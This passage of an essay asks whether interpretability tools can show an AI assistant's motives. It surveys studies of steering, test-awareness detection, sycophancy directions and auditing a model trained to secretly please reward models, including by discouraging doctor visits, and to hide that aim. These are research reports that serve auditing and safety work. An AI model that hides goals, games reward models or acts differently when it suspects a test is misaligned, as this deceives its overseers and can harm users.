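Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this to reverse an incentive. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude always gave an odd number without the formula, but nearly always gave an even one when the formula was included. It never mentioned the reward, although the explanations described it as weighing both kinds of answer. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations of a single activation and steered Claude with the difference. This produced odd numbers more often than steering in a random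 direction did.

So the answer depended on what the model represented as rewarded, and the closing system's advice would too. The finding is fragile, because small details of the prompt changed which kind of number Claude gave, and the experiment did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public service. The experiment also didn't test a case where someone's welfare was at stake.

In another experiment, Claude wrote a couplet, and the explanations mentioned "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before Claude had begun the second line, which would end with that word. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation changed the rhyme about half the time. A model can therefore plan what it will write several words later, though this doesn't show that it chooses its words based on how a reader will react.

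In the other experiment, the researchers gave Claude a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The researchers estimated how much each internal feature contributed to the reply and found that both numbers had influenced it, but that Claude's own earlier calculation had influenced it more. Tracing Maria's weakness would require a similar comparison, but "harm to Maria" is much vaguer than the last digits of a number.

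The method can also help with systems that recognise tests. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude suspected a test in 16 per cent of cases in a coding evaluation of destructive behaviour, though Claude never said so. The figure was 26 per cent on a standard set of programming problems and under 1 per cent in real conversations. These readings are useful for comparisons but can miss a lot. In a test about blackmail, they detected suspicion less often than Claude openly expressed it, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

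### How often the text is wrong

Explanations of activations can convey the gist of an activation even when most of their details are false or unsupported. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the versions that Anthropic released for four open models. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the assertions contradicted the text that the model had read or had no support in it. For a passage giving a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one explanation offered "Kristopher Ellis", among other names. However, a separate model that saw only the explanations classified the original passages correctly 79 to 86 per cent of the time.

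The error rate needs careful interpretation because Lek and colleagues compared assertions with the source text, not with the model's computation. If a system's aim appeared nowhere in the conversation, a statement about that aim could count as unsupported whether it was true or false, and nobody could use the transcript to check which it was. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise trusting broad themes more than details, especially themes that recur across neighbouring tokens. A single explanation that mentioned a plan to wait until Maria was tired would be a reason to run an experiment.

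Better training reduces the false details, but it hasn't yet helped with the kind of question we'd ask about motives. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) showed a small model 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct answer, followed by one with the square beside a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether it had caused the mistake. A judge then tried to work this out from the explanations alone.

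Rewarding accurate claims at the end of training substantially reduced false claims, and giving the method activations from more layers improved several other results. Neither change made the judge better at telling a misled model from a mistaken one. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances, which is what researchers need to know about Maria's assistant.

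In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with ordinary conversations. They collected surprising behaviours and measured which changes to the prompt removed them. In one case, a model misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Other models then tried to predict the effect of such changes, either from the transcript alone or with one of three tools for reading activations. None of the tools improved the predictions. The text explanations usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that mattered.

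This is strong evidence against trying to read a motive directly from the activations. It is weaker evidence against the four experiments, because Karvonen and colleagues deliberately excluded tools that intervene in the model. Steering and patching are such tools, and they test whether Maria's loneliness caused the reply without needing a sentence that states it.

Another method uses an activation oracle, a model trained to interpret activations and answer questions about them. Researchers could ask one whether an assistant is trying to help, but Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, report problems with vague and invented answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that an oracle's stated confidence can fail to reflect the uncertainty in its own activations. A leading question about manipulation could easily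 produce a plausible but unfounded account of it.

### Auditing a model with a hidden aim

The closest existing evidence about a motive comes from a model that Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced in 2025. They trained it to have a hidden aim of pleasing reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. In the original auditing game, four human teams tried to discover what was wrong with the model, and three found the aim using its internal features, training data and behaviour.

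Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how such a model acquires its aim. A version of Claude Haiku 3.5 first learned from invented documents about a supposed Oxford study, which listed 52 things that reward models rate highly. Some were harmless, such as chocolate in recipes. Others could hurt users, such as not advising them to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide this.

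AI auditors with text explanations of a model's activations, but no access to its training data, found its hidden aim in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Without the explanations, they succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other tools for examining internals. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found explanations describing this as a known bias of reward models.

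This is the right kind of aim to look for, since a model that discourages a visit to the doctor to score well has put approval above the user's good. Reading internals clearly helped, though the auditors still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. An audit succeeded if it showed that the model represented its habits as exploiting reward models' errors. That is evidence of what the model represents, but showing that the represented approval drives the habits would require an intervention.

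The invented documents may also have made the aim unusually easy to find, because they gave it a name. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, including excessive deference to users. Models trained on documents describing their behaviour were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations of it. The most effective tools used other models to generate varied prompts. An assistant that had learned from ratings to exploit lonely users would not have been trained on documents describing its behaviour, so its aim might be harder to put into words.

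### Two kinds of agreement

Other research has separated behaviours that look the same from outside. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) studied sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and exaggerated praise. They call agreement sycophantic if a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and a model that knows better repeats the mistake, and genuine if the user says 6 and the model agrees. The researchers found a direction for each behaviour by subtracting average activations, as Ha and colleagues did for the parts of empathy.

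The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the early layers of a Qwen model, the two kinds of agreement had a similarity of about 0.99, so those layers seemed to represent agreement without distinguishing the two kinds. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. Praise remained nearly perpendicular to both. Steering toward sycophantic agreement changed its rate by 16.63 percentage points, averaged across layers, while the most affected of the other behaviours changed by 1.02 points. The separation was weaker on harder questions, but steering still mostly affected the targeted behaviour.

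An assistant's agreement with Maria could therefore come from different internal states even when the words are identical. But Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted the examples by whether the user's claim was true, so the two directions may only reflect whether the model is repeating something false. If an assistant agrees that Maria's roof leaks only to please her, and the roof does leak, their sorting counts this as genuine agreement. Researchers could get closer to motive by taking only true claims and sorting them by whether the model would also have agreed if the user had said the opposite.

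### Whether behaviour can fix an aim

A sceptic might doubt that any experiment can identify a system's aim. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives a mathematical reason for this doubt. It describes an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy π, written p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

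The helping system could have Maria's welfare as its reward and a planner that maximises it. It could also have harm to Maria as its reward and a planner that minimises it. Or it could have no reward and a planner that produces the helpful behaviour anyway. All three descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching the system for longer wouldn't show which is correct. Choosing the simplest description wouldn't either, because reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to a description's length, and the version with no reward is among the simplest.

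Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge one another's aims all the time and often agree. They conclude that people share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, which they didn't learn from observation alone. Judging a machine's motive by the outcome it keeps pursuing relies on an assumption of this kind, which rules out the case of an enemy who always helps Maria by mistake.

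This may seem to settle the question by definition, and it would be a poor reply if someone later repaired the enemy's planner and left its reward unchanged. But the proof gives the observer only the policy, while researchers who examine the network also learn about the planner. If they find a quantity that tracks Maria's welfare, and raising it for one reply makes the system choose that reply, they have evidence about how the system turns its evaluations into actions.

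### Whether a network has only one explanation

Examining a network's internals poses a similar difficulty, because several explanations can fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first".

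The network was small enough for the researchers to count the explanations that met the field's usual standards. They found 85 parts of the network that could each perform the task perfectly alone, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per part. They then started with just two candidate algorithms and found that both fitted the network, with 159 perfect ways to locate them in it. Larger networks generally had many more explanations, though training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number.

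*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a broader result. If researchers may use any function, however complicated, to map a network's activations to the steps of an algorithm, then under fairly weak assumptions they can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for a grammatical task. With that much freedom, a researcher could find concern for Maria even in an untrained network.

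Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that this problem disappears if researchers allow only simple translations, such as the weighted sums that ordinary probes use. With that restriction, researchers could miss a motive that the network encodes in a more complicated way. But *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly, so simple translations are a reasonable place to start.

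Restricting the translations doesn't answer Méloux and colleagues, because their explanations were already simple. A better reply is that researchers can learn what they want to know about Maria's assistant without finding a unique algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that interpretations can't be unique because they depend on the chosen level of abstraction. Two explanations may differ on every intermediate step and still both imply that the advice changes with Maria's welfare rather than her approval.

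The difficulty remains serious if an explanation based on welfare and one based on approval both fit every experiment so far. To tell them apart, researchers need a case in which the two predict different advice. If no such case exists, Maria will get the same treatment whichever explanation is right. But researchers can test only a limited number of cases, so they could miss the one that matters to her.

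### Whether approval and welfare are separate inside the model

The proposed experiments also assume that a system represents approval and welfare separately. If the answers people liked in training were always the ones that were good for them, training would have put no pressure on the network to distinguish the two. Then researchers couldn't lower one while holding the other fixed. Similarly, the program that learned to play CoinRun was under no pressure to distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level while the coin was always there.

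Language models learn from a great deal of text in which people dislike what helps them or approve of what harms them, as when children hate the medicine that cures them or victims speak warmly of swindlers. A capable model can therefore probably represent the difference between approval and welfare. The Qwen model's two kinds of agreement show that a distinction absent from early layers can appear in later ones. But a model can represent a difference in a story and still rely on a single measure of "good reply" when it gives advice.

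Researchers can test whether the system distinguishes approval from welfare by using cases where they differ, such as an offer that Maria likes but that would ruin her. They could also train the system on such cases. If its internal measures of approval and welfare still vary together whenever it chooses its advice, the probes may be too crude to separate them, or the system may represent both as one quantity. If it has only one quantity, nobody should expect it to choose Maria's good when she would prefer something else.

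### What the other person contributes

A care ethicist could accept all these replies and still object that researchers are looking in the wrong place. For Noddings, the caring relation is complete only when the other person recognises the care. Nothing inside an assistant can show that Maria recognises its care, just as a scan of a mother's brain can't show that her son feels cared for. Tronto would add that good care depends on how the person receiving it responds, which the carer can't settle in advance.

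Evidence from inside an assistant bears on whether the carer's side of the relation exists, though the objection is right about the relation itself. Maria's recognition can't settle whether the carer's side exists, since the closing system might also make her feel cared for. Noddings could rely only on fallible signs in a carer's conduct. With a machine, researchers can also alter the internal states that might be its motives and see what changes.

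Internals could also help show how an assistant uses Maria's response. Suppose she takes its advice and writes a week later to thank it warmly, mentioning in passing that she hasn't slept since. A system that treats her reply as a score would register mainly the thanks. A system that treats it as evidence about how she is would register the sleeplessness, lower its estimate of how well the advice had served her, and ask about it. Researchers could record the system's internal representations of her approval and of how she is, before and after her message, then patch each to find out which one produced the next reply. They would still have to ask Maria, and perhaps her sister, whether the advice had helped her.
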